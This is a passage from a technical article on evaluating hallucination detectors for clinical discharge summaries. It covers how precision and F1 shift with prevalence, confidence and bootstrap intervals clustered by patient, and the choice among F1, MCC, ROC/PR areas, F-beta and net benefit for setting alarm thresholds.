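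The peer reviews show how well the conversion works when the assumption fails. On planted errors, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.13, which gives a precision of 0.87 in an evenly split test. At the 1.7% prevalence of the real reviews, the converted precision is 0.10. The measured precision was 0.07, because false alarms were more common on real reviews than on the planted test. The converted figure was too high, but far closer than the original 0.87.

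A detector's threshold may change too. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and their fine-tuned model to maximize F1, and the best threshold at 35% prevalence is usually too low at 1.47%. A converted F1 applies to the old threshold. Raising the threshold changes R and f, so the evaluator has to measure them again before converting.

### Three published remedies

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting precision and F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. The prevalence axis should be logarithmic, so that 10%, 1% and 0.1% are evenly spaced. If two detectors' curves cross, the plot shows the prevalence at which their ranking changes. Brabec and colleagues point out that reporting a single value also lets researchers pick the prevalence at which their own method scores best.

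They advise against the alternative of discarding test items until the prevalence looks realistic. To demonstrate the problem, they used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where 0.1% of the images showed one. They estimated its precision at 1% prevalence in two ways, by applying the formula to all the images and by discarding most of the negatives at random. Thirty random reductions, each leaving 5,000 images, gave considerably different curves. The study of hijacked agents found the same weakness in discarding positives. An earlier version of that study had discarded them to reach 2% prevalence, and its uncertainty interval for one detector was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from keeping every item and reweighting.

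Keeping every item doesn't remove the uncertainty in the false positive rate, f, which matters most when f is small. In one of Brabec and colleagues' examples, a classifier has a recall of 0.60 ± 0.06 and an f of 0.001. If f is accurate to within 0.0001, the range of possible converted precision is at most 0.10 wide at any prevalence. If f is accurate only to within 0.0005, the range can be about 0.31 wide, from 0.34 to 0.66 at a prevalence of 0.145%.

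Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, turn the conversion into a metric. The evaluator picks a reference prevalence π₀ and multiplies the count of false positives by a weight:

weight = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Calibrated precision is TP / (TP + weight × FP), and calibrated F1 combines it with recall as usual. For CuraView, moving from a hallucination rate of 40% to 1.47% gives a weight of about 45. With 812 correct and 188 false flags, precision becomes 812 / (812 + 45 × 188), or 0.09, as in the table above. Siblini and colleagues tested the weighted formula on a set of credit card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, and found that it gave nearly the same results as averaging over 1,000 random reductions of the data.

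Calibration is useful for comparing groups with different prevalence. If a detector has a higher F1 on surgical summaries than on medical ones, the surgical summaries may simply contain more hallucinations. Scoring both at the same π₀ removes that explanation. Similarly, if a detector's F1 falls over several months, the detector could have got worse or the note-writing model could have improved, and using the same π₀ throughout removes the second explanation.

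The choice of π₀ can change how models rank. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets with different metrics. On the four datasets with under 1% positives, rankings by F1 calibrated to 50% agreed poorly with rankings by ordinary F1, because the calibrated version gives false positives far less weight. They recommend a π₀ close to the real prevalence or, to anticipate the worst case, the lowest rate expected in use. For discharge summaries, calibrating to 50% would give too little weight to the false alarms that clinicians will see.

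Flach and Kull rescale the scores instead. Precision gain measures how far precision has risen from π towards 1, on a harmonic scale, and recall gain does the same for recall. F-gain is their average when precision and recall count equally:

F-gain = (F1 − π) / ((1 − π)F1)

Flagging everything gets an F-gain of 0.5 at any prevalence, so a detector with a higher F-gain beats it. The prompted Claude has an F-gain of 0.86 on RAGTruth's question answering, 0.79 on HaluEval, 0.76 on TRIVIA+ and 0.57 on Dolly. Its F-gain is highest on RAGTruth, where its F1 is lowest.

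F-gain is much less useful for predicting how many false alarms readers will face. Substituting the formula for precision shows that precision gain equals 1 − f/R, which doesn't depend on prevalence, while recall gain approaches 1 as hallucinations become rare. Siblini and colleagues note that both gains are mostly close to 1 in very unbalanced data, so good and mediocre detectors are hard to tell apart. If 40% of CuraView's test sentences were hallucinated, lowering that share to 1.47% would raise its F-gain from 0.86 to 0.92, even though nine in ten of its flags would then be false.

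For a clinical detector, the most informative of these remedies is the plot against prevalence, with the test prevalence and the best estimate of the real prevalence marked. If there is room for only a few numbers, an evaluator should publish R, f and the counts of hallucinated and sound sentences in the test, so that readers can calculate precision and F1 for their own hospital's rate.

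## Labelling enough sentences and putting error bars on the score

Recall and the false positive rate are estimates, and their accuracy depends on how many sentences an evaluator has labelled. In ordinary clinical notes, recall is much harder to estimate than the false positive rate because it uses only the hallucinated sentences, which are rare. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, as in the consultation notes, a sample the size of CuraView's test set (1,103 sentences) would contain about 16 hallucinations on average, but could easily contain as few as 9 or as many as 24 by chance.

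Suppose a detector flags 14 of the 16 hallucinated sentences and 52 of the 1,087 sound ones. Its measured recall is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 97%. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.) The detector could be missing a third of all hallucinations or only 3%. Its false positive rate of 4.8% has a much narrower interval, from 3.7% to 6.2%.

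| Hallucinated sentences flagged | Sentences to label at 1.47% | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 1,100 | 64% to 97% |
| 35 of 40 | 2,700 | 74% to 95% |
| 88 of 100 | 6,800 | 80% to 93% |
| 350 of 400 | 27,200 | 84% to 90% |

At CuraView's average of 22 sentences per patient, 6,800 sentences is about 310 discharge summaries. Getting 100 positives by planting errors takes less work, but the interval then accounts only for sampling error, not for any difference between planted and natural errors.

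A sample described by its margin of error can sound more adequate than it is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), which criticizes how vendors of legal search software use statistics, notes that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" means a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, such as prevalence, and not to recall. At a prevalence of 1.47%, a sample of 385 sentences contains about six hallucinations.

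### An interval for F1

F1 isn't a simple percentage, so the usual interval for a percentage doesn't apply to it directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, solve this with a related measure, F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN). This is a simple share, and F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*), so an interval for F* converts into one for F1. For a share p of n items, the Wilson method gives these limits, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

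(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In their example, a program that looks for suggestions in forum posts has 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 misses. F* is 77/131, or 0.588, and F1 is 0.740, with an interval of 0.669 to 0.801. The detector with 14 true positives, 52 false positives and 2 misses has an F1 of 0.34, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.48.

Lam and colleagues compared four methods on simulated test sets. With small samples, the textbook interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true F1 too rarely, and its upper limit could exceed 1. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Lam and colleagues recommend two versions of the Wilson method, including the one above.

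Ye and colleagues consider CuraView's 1,103 test sentences sufficient for stable estimates across seven types of error, but they report F1 without intervals. If 40% of the sentences were hallucinated, the F1 of 0.823 would have a reasonably narrow interval of about 0.79 to 0.85. But an error type that made up 5% of the hallucinated sentences would have only about 22 examples, and a detector that flagged 13 of them could have a true recall from 39% to 77%.

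### Sentences from the same patient

All these intervals assume that each sentence is independent, but a detector's mistakes tend to cluster by patient. If a record is missing its medication list, every sentence about medicines may look unsupported. If a summary repeats a wrong diagnosis three times, a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again.

The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs:

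design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per patient. The correlation ρ measures how alike the detector's results are on two sentences from the same patient, from 0 (no more alike than results on different patients) to 1 (always the same). With 22 sentences per patient and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.1. The 1,103 sentences therefore give as much information as about 356 independent ones, and the intervals should be √3.1, or 1.76, times as wide. If ρ were 1, the sentences would give as much information as 50 independent ones, one per patient.

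Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without this adjustment for three language-model tests whose questions come in groups. The design effect is the square of the adjusted standard error divided by the unadjusted one. The last column gives the value of ρ calculated from the design effect, assuming the groups are equal in size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Adjusted / unadjusted standard error | Implied ρ |
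|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 0.5 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 0.1 |

None of these tests involves clinical notes, but they suggest that a ρ of 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a hallucination detector, the groups are patients.

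Even a small ρ can widen the interval substantially when groups are large. Asgari and colleagues labelled 12,999 sentences, which seem to come from 25 consultations, or about 520 sentences each. A ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of 6.2 and widen the interval around the 1.47% rate from 1.3–1.7% to about 1.0–2.0%.

For recall, m is the number of hallucinated sentences per patient. If 16 hallucinations are scattered over 50 patients, few patients have more than one, and clustering hardly affects the interval. If nine of the 16 are in one patient's summary, recall depends heavily on that patient. In a test with hallucinations planted in 40% of sentences, each patient has about nine hallucinated sentences, and a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.8.

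Labelling a few sentences from each of many patients is therefore more informative than labelling whole summaries. Two sentences from each of 550 patients have a design effect of 1.1, so the 1,100 sentences are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones. But clinicians have to read 550 records instead of 50, which may take more time than labelling the extra sentences that whole summaries require.

### Resampling patients

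The design effect is useful for planning a test. For the final score, a bootstrap is better because it needs no value for ρ and works for any metric, including F1. It imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the patients already labelled:

1. List the 50 patients, keeping each patient's sentences, gold labels and flags together.
2. Draw 50 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
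3. Pool all the sentences of the drawn patients, counting a patient's sentences twice if the patient was drawn twice, and calculate F1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the F1 scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval. The reported F1 is still the one from the original data.

In its discussion of medical imaging, *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (2017) gives the reason for drawing patients, which is that the patient is a random factor but a lesion within a patient is not. Repeating a hospital study would similarly bring in new patients, each with a whole summary, rather than a new mix of single sentences.

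Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated a diagnostic test on 100 animals with six measurements each and calculated 95% intervals for the test's AUC. They first resampled single measurements, which ignores that measurements from the same animal are related. These intervals contained the true value only 74% to 82% of the time when differences between animals accounted for 45% of the variation, and 55% to 65% of the time when they accounted for 98%. Intervals from resampling whole animals contained it about 94% of the time in both cases.

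Medical AI studies use the method. *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy* applied it to 7,237 videos from 992 tuberculosis patients, with 1,000 resamples. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* used 5,000 resamples of patients to calculate intervals for sensitivity and the false positive rate.

The bootstrap fails when a detector makes no mistakes of the kind a score measures. If it flags all 16 hallucinated sentences, every resample has a recall of 100% and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 runs from 81% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty, although it ignores clustering. A bootstrap with very few patients is also unreliable, because it can't represent the kinds of patient missing from the sample.

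### Comparing two detectors

An evaluator should compare two detectors on the same patients, because some summaries are hard for both and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that shared difficulty. In each bootstrap round, the evaluator calculates both F1 scores on the same resampled patients and records the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the sample is good evidence that one detector is better on this kind of text.

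Miller gives a formula for the gain. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them, then:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two detectors differ by 0.07 in F1 and each score has a standard error of 0.03. Treating the scores as uncorrelated gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.15 for the difference. If the correlation r between the scores is 0.5, the interval is 0.01 to 0.13, which excludes zero. The detectors' separate intervals overlap, so checking only for overlap would miss this difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements paired and clustered comparisons for language-model evaluations.

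Pairing matters when comparing CuraView's two fine-tuned models, which scored 0.831 and 0.803 on contradictions. If 40% of the test sentences were contradicted, the unpaired interval around their 0.028 difference would be about ±0.04, even without clustering. The published scores therefore aren't enough to tell which model is better. A paired analysis might be, but it needs both models' predictions for each sentence.

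The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to compare two detectors. In Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × V / δ² independent items, where δ is the difference and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. If the detectors disagree on 20% of hallucinated sentences and their recall differs by 10 percentage points, V is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19. The evaluator then needs about 149 hallucinated sentences, which means labelling roughly 10,100 sentences if 1.47% are hallucinated. If recall differs by only 5 points, the evaluator needs about 620 hallucinated sentences.

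### Estimating recall without labelling everything

A hospital that labels only the flagged sentences, which clinicians review anyway, can estimate precision but not recall, because the hallucinated sentences that the detector missed are all unflagged. It can estimate recall by also labelling a random sample of the unflagged sentences.

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 sentences. Clinicians label all 500 and find that 120 are hallucinated, so precision is 24%. They then label 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged sentences, chosen at random, and find 3 hallucinations. Scaling up gives 3 × 9,500 / 1,000, or 28.5 missed hallucinations. Estimated recall is 120 / (120 + 28.5), or 81%.

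The uncertainty comes almost entirely from those 3 sentences. Finding 3 in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 0.87%, or between 6 and 83 missed hallucinations in the 9,500 unflagged sentences. Recall is therefore between 59% and 95%. Labelling 2,000 of them and finding 6 hallucinations would narrow the recall range only to about 66% to 92%.

F1 for the same 10,000 sentences is 240 / (500 + 148.5), or 0.37, and it varies only from 0.34 to 0.38 over the same range of missed hallucinations. The 380 false flags affect the score much more than the missed hallucinations do, so F1 can have a narrow interval even when recall is very uncertain.

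A simple random sample of 1,500 sentences would estimate recall about as well. It would contain about 22 hallucinations, 18 of them flagged, giving an interval of 60% to 95% for recall. But only about 75 sentences would be flagged, so it would estimate precision much less accurately. Sampling flagged and unflagged sentences separately makes the most sense when people will review the flagged ones anyway, because labelling the unflagged sample is then the only extra work.

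*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample of unflagged items can make recall look perfect when it isn't. In the example, a sample of 300 unflagged sentences would have a 41% chance of containing no hallucinations. The estimated recall would then be 100%, though the true recall could be as low as 51%. Webber points out that this creates a perverse incentive, because people who evaluate their own system are less likely to find a miss if they check fewer items.

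The recall estimate can also be too high on average. Webber describes a search that returned 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. With samples of 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents, the average estimate was 31%. Webber recommends using the samples to simulate many plausible numbers of relevant documents in each group, calculating recall for each simulation, and taking the interval from those values. For the hallucination example, this gives nearly the same interval as the simpler calculation.

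Using detector scores to choose which unflagged sentences to label can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes a similar method for social media platforms, which EU law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. The method uses a classifier to divide posts into groups, then samples the groups at different rates. Suppose 20 of the 28.5 missed hallucinations are among the 500 unflagged sentences with scores closest to the threshold. Labelling 200 of those and 800 of the others would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 16 to 11, roughly as much as doubling the original sample would. Even if the scores are uninformative, the estimate is still right on average as long as each group is weighted by its size.

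### Training the same detector again

A fine-tuned detector's score also depends on the random seed, a number that determines things such as the order of the training examples. Resampling patients doesn't measure this variation, because every resample uses predictions from the same trained model.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained two sizes of Llama-2 on RAGTruth with five seeds each and tested them on 2,700 answers. One run at each size failed to produce usable output. Across the remaining four runs at each size, the larger model had an average F1 of 0.788 and the smaller one 0.748. The difference was 0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.055 to 0.134, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger detector is better.

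The larger model's four usable runs had a standard deviation of only 0.009. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the smaller model. The interval for the larger model's best run is only about ±0.02 if the 2,700 answers are treated as independent. A single run of each model could therefore show a large difference with a small error bar and still be misleading. Mulakkayala and colleagues had originally analysed only seed 42, which turned out to give the larger model's best score of the five, 0.796.

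A hospital evaluating one finished detector needs only the uncertainty from its patients, because it will use that exact model. A claim that one model size or training set is better than another requires repeated training with different seeds. Ye and colleagues make such a claim about curated training data but report only one score for each version. Failed runs should be reported as a separate failure rate. Including them in the averages gives 0.713 and 0.601, which mixes the quality of the working detectors with the chance that a run produces no detector.

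Prompted detectors need no training, but their verdicts can still change from run to run. Miller recommends running the model several times on each item and averaging the results, rather than lowering its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to get steadier scores. Running a detector five times on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients doesn't add any sentences or patients, so the evaluator has to keep all five verdicts on a sentence together when resampling.

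## Choosing a metric and an alarm threshold

An F1 with a narrow confidence interval can still be the wrong metric for choosing a detector. In an example from Christen and colleagues, three classifiers judge the same 1,000 items, 300 of them positive, and all get an F1 of 0.769.

| Classifier | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 100 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
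| B | 195 | 12 | 0.942 | 0.650 |
| C | 280 | 148 | 0.654 | 0.933 |

If the items were sentences in discharge summaries, B would miss 105 hallucinations and C only 20, but C would raise 12 times as many false alarms. A hospital should pick C if it wants to catch nearly every error, and B if its doctors have little time for false alarms. F1 isn't useful for this choice, so Christen and colleagues insist that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall.

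### The case against F1

Christen and colleagues also object that F1 ignores true negatives. In cancer screening, for example, it matters to healthy people how many of them the test clears. This objection is weaker for hallucination detection, because an unflagged sound sentence creates no extra work for the doctor, and F1 already counts flagged sound sentences as false positives.

Their third objection is that the weight F1 gives to recall depends on the detector. F1 equals a weighted average of recall R and precision P, pR + (1 − p)P, where the weight on recall is p = P / (P + R). This weight is 0.59 for B and 0.41 for C, so recall counts more for B, which has the worse recall. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler, since the importance of recall should depend on the problem and not on the detector.

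The harmonic mean in F1 is meant to penalize whichever of precision and recall is weaker. Van Rijsbergen assumed that users will give up some precision for more recall, but less and less as recall improves. That may be true of people searching a library, but it is unrelated to how much harm a wrong dose does compared with the time a false alarm wastes.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested 32 measures against two requirements. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. Second, it should either describe purely statistical performance or take proper account of the consequences of each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both requirements, fourteen met one, and F1 was the only measure that met neither.

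### The case for F1

Huang and Lane defend F1 as the main score for *SHAM-Bench*, their benchmark of hallucinated spans, on the grounds that it directly measures how well the flagged text matches the hallucinated text. They reject measures that cover all possible thresholds because these need confidence scores, which several of the detectors they tested don't produce. They also reject measures that give equal weight to non-hallucinated text, because these are further from the goal of finding hallucinations.

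These are good reasons for a public leaderboard, which has to rank very different detectors for unknown users, but they are less convincing for a hospital, which knows roughly what its doctors will tolerate.

A small change also makes F1 easier to interpret. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *F\*: an interpretable transformation of the F-measure*, propose F* = F1 / (2 − F1), the measure that Lam and colleagues used for confidence intervals. CuraView's curated model has an F1 of 0.823 on contradicted and unsupported sentences together, so its F* is 0.70. Of the sentences that were hallucinated, flagged or both, 70% were both. F* ranks detectors in the same order as F1.

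The critics accept F1 under certain conditions. Hand, Christen and Kirielle consider it acceptable to ignore true negatives in document search and fraud detection, where the number of correctly ignored items is huge and of no interest, but not in medical diagnosis. A detector that checks single sentences is closer to fraud detection than to diagnosis, even when the sentences are about patients. In a stricter 2023 review, Christen and colleagues recommend considering F1 only if there is clear evidence that mistakes on one of the classes don't matter. Clinical detectors don't meet this condition, because false alarms matter. But the condition is stricter than necessary, since false alarms lower F1.

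### One detector, five scores

The choice of metric matters a lot when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector has the curated model's recall of 0.835 and a false positive rate of 12.9%, which is the rate implied if 40% of the test sentences were hallucinated. The table compares the detector's scores at 40% prevalence and at the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes.

| Measure | At 40% | At 1.47% | Question it answers |
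|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.87 | How often is the verdict on a random sentence right? |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | How often would it be right if half the sentences were hallucinated? |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.09 | How often is a flag right? |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | How closely do the flagged sentences match the hallucinated ones? |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.25 | How strongly do flags and gold labels correlate? |

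Accuracy rises slightly at the lower prevalence, although nine in ten flags are now false.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound sentences that the detector doesn't flag. It doesn't change with prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing tests with different mixes of sentences. But it penalizes missing 1% of the hallucinated sentences as much as flagging 1% of the sound ones. At 1.47% prevalence there are 67 sound sentences for every hallucinated one, so one miss counts as much as 67 false alarms, compared with 1.5 at 40% prevalence.

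The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells of the error table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. It also stays the same if an evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes. In the 100-sentence example from the first section, swapping them raises F1 from 0.55 to 0.94, but MCC is 0.49 either way.

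Lin and colleagues report both MCC and F1 for their benchmark of peer reviews, and the two measures rank different prompted models first. When judging whole reviews, GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, 0.68, with an MCC of 0.21. Qwen3-32B has the highest MCC, 0.25, with an F1 of only 0.62. About half the reviews contain a planted error, so flagging every review would give an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2's lead in F1 therefore comes mostly from flagging a lot of reviews, which MCC does not reward. Its recall is 0.89, but its precision is only 0.55.

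Such disagreements are common. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) ranked four classifiers on two datasets by ten measures and got very different orders. One reason for writing the paper was that researchers so often choose a measure because others in their field use it. That was also one of Huang and Lane's reasons for choosing F1.

### Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

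All five metrics in the table apply to one threshold. If a detector gives each sentence a score, an evaluator can calculate the detector's recall, precision and false positive rate at every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under each curve summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number.

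The area under the ROC curve (the AUC described earlier) is the probability that a random hallucinated sentence gets a higher score than a random sound one. Suppose a detector ranks ten sentences from most to least suspicious, and the two hallucinated ones come first and fifth. The first outranks all eight sound sentences and the other outranks five, so the detector orders 13 of the 16 pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.81.

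The usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve is average precision, the mean of the precision at each hallucinated sentence in the ranking. Here the hallucinated sentences rank first and fifth, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/5 and the average precision is 0.70. Replacing each sound sentence with ten similar ones moves the second hallucination to 32nd place and lowers average precision to 0.53, but the ROC area stays at 0.81. A detector that ranks sentences at random has an ROC area of about 0.5 at any prevalence, but a precision-recall area about equal to the prevalence.

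*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the precision-recall area isn't generally better than the ROC area for comparing models when classes are unbalanced. Many researchers prefer it for rare classes because they think the ROC area makes detectors look too good. But the precision-recall area can give too much weight to improvements in groups where positives are more common. If surgical summaries contained more hallucinations than medical ones, for example, a detector could score higher by getting better on surgical summaries at the expense of medical ones.

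Van Calster and colleagues also defend the ROC area. They argue that it measures only how well a model separates the two classes, and that it's wrong to criticize it for not measuring something else. They recommend reporting it and advise against the precision-recall area. Christen and colleagues, however, think nobody should use the ROC area to compare classifiers, because it averages over a distribution of thresholds that differs between classifiers. They leave open whether the precision-recall area has the same flaw.

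*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, October 2026) shows how the two areas can disagree on hallucinations. Gupta and Buscaldi trained detectors to find the token where a hallucination starts, using the internal activations of SmolLM2, a small language model. Only 265 of the 10,985 test tokens (2.4%) were starting points.

| Detector | ROC area | Precision-recall area | F1 |
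|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately (MLP) | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.35 |
| Reads the whole sequence (BERT-CRF) | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.33 |
| Uses attention patterns | 0.931 | 0.371 | – |

A precision-recall area means little without the prevalence, which determines the area expected from random guessing. The sequence model's area of 0.362 is 15 times the 0.024 expected from guessing. For tokens that continue a hallucination, the same model has a higher area, 0.446, but this is only 1.7 times the 0.266 expected from guessing.

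The order of the first two detectors also depends on whether they are compared by precision-recall area or ROC area. A detector can improve its precision-recall area by moving a few hallucinations to the very top of the ranking, even if others sink to the bottom, which lowers its ROC area more. These differences are small, though, and come from a single training run.

Both areas include thresholds that no hospital would use, such as those at which the detector would flag half of every summary. Hand and colleagues (2024) warn that the detector with the larger area may not be the better one at the threshold a user adopts. The ROC area also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change its ROC area, but doctors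 who followed the new estimates would advise even the highest-risk patients against the more thorough operation.

The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves are most useful early on, when developers are choosing between detectors and don't yet know the threshold. The precision-recall area is more informative if hallucinations are as common in the test set as in ordinary use. Otherwise the ROC area is safer, because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

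### Where F1 puts the threshold

Many evaluators choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this threshold is half the highest achievable F1 when scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 20% of sentences with a score of 0.2 are hallucinated.

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged sentences and the number of gold positives. Flagging one more sentence, which has a probability q of being hallucinated, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2q is greater than the current F1, so the detector should flag the sentence only if q is more than half of F1. The same kind of calculation gives different thresholds for other measures. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a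 threshold of half the precision for a measure proportional to precision times recall.

The rule makes an uninformative detector, one that assigns every sentence the same score, flag every sentence. At a prevalence of 1.47%, that score is 0.0147. Flagging everything gives the best possible F1, 0.029, so the threshold is half that, 0.0145, and every sentence scores just above it. Lipton and colleagues point out that this is undesirable when positives are rare. A developer who maximizes F1 can therefore end up with more flags on the kinds of sentence for which the detector's scores are least informative.

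Minimizing the cost of errors leads to a different threshold. Let c_FN be the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. Leaving a sentence unflagged costs q × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when:

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the detector should flag every sentence with at least a 10% chance of being hallucinated. This threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so it applies equally to good and bad detectors. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the F1 it achieves, so a developer who maximizes F1 implicitly treats a miss as being as bad as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms.

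| Best F1 | Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.415 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

Maximizing F1 changes the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm from row to row, but missing a wrong dose doesn't become six times worse because the detector is weaker or hallucinations are rarer. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms should use a threshold of 0.10 in all three rows, even though in the first row that would give a lower F1 than a threshold of 0.415.

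Both rules need calibrated scores, and calibration on a test set with many errors doesn't hold for ordinary notes. If only the share of hallucinated sentences changes, from 40% to 1.47%, the odds that a sentence is hallucinated fall by a factor of about 45. A score that corresponds to a 90% chance of hallucination in the test set corresponds to a chance of about 17% in ordinary notes. To flag every sentence with a real chance of at least 10%, the hospital would have to set the threshold at 0.83 on the test-set scale.

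Thresholds also affect comparisons between detectors. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes a test of several classifiers on 100,000 artificial examples with very unbalanced classes. The best classifier had an F1 of 58.0% at the default thresholds. Adjusting the thresholds raised two of the classifiers to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data. If only one developer has tuned the threshold, a comparison may therefore reflect the tuning more than the quality of the detectors. The threshold should be tuned on different patients from those in the test, or the score will be too high.

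### F-beta and net benefit

Evaluators who care more about misses than false alarms often use F-beta, van Rijsbergen's general version of F1:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

In the denominator of F2, where β is 2, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, while in F0.5 it counts a quarter as much. The ranking of CuraView's two fine-tuned models at finding contradictions (E4) depends on β.

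| | Recall | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Original | 0.748 | 0.867 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

F-beta doesn't give a miss a fixed weight relative to a false alarm either. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F-beta equals the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β². A developer who maximizes F2 therefore implicitly counts a miss as 4.7 false alarms if the highest achievable F2 is 0.88, but as 15.7 if it is 0.30.

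Christen and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed weight w and calculating wR + (1 − w)P instead, with w = 1/2 as the default. This makes the weights explicit, but it returns to the ordinary average, which gave a detector that flags everything the same score as a working one in the 100-sentence example. A better suggestion of theirs is to set the thresholds so that every detector flags the same number of sentences. The detector with the most correct flags then has the highest precision, recall and F1. This suits a hospital whose staff can review, say, 20 flags per 1,000 sentences.

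Net benefit puts the costs directly into the score, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend it for judging whether a model is useful in practice. If doctors consider one caught error to be worth k false alarms, then for n sentences:

net benefit = (TP − FP / k) / n

Net benefit is the number of caught errors per sentence, minus a penalty for false alarms. A detector that flags nothing has a net benefit of 0, so a negative value means the hospital would be better off without the detector.

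At 40% prevalence, the detector in the table of five scores catches 334 hallucinations per 1,000 sentences, with 77 false alarms. If k is 9, its net benefit is 325 per 1,000. Flagging everything would give 333, so doctors would do better to check every sentence at this prevalence. At 1.47% prevalence, the detector catches 12 hallucinations with 127 false alarms, and its net benefit with the same k is about −2 per 1,000. It is then worth using only if doctors would accept more than about 10 false alarms for each error caught.

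People may disagree about k, so decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of k values, along with lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. This also works for a detector that outputs only yes or no, because the calculation needs only its counts of correct and false flags.

### Choosing between CuraView's two fine-tuned models

Ye and colleagues emphasize recall on contradictions because they consider a missed safety-critical error worse than a false alarm. They don't specify how much worse, but the choice between their curated and original models depends on it. The table shows each model's results per 100 contradicted sentences. The last column assumes that contradicted sentences made up 40% of the test sentences and make up 1.47% of the sentences in ordinary notes.

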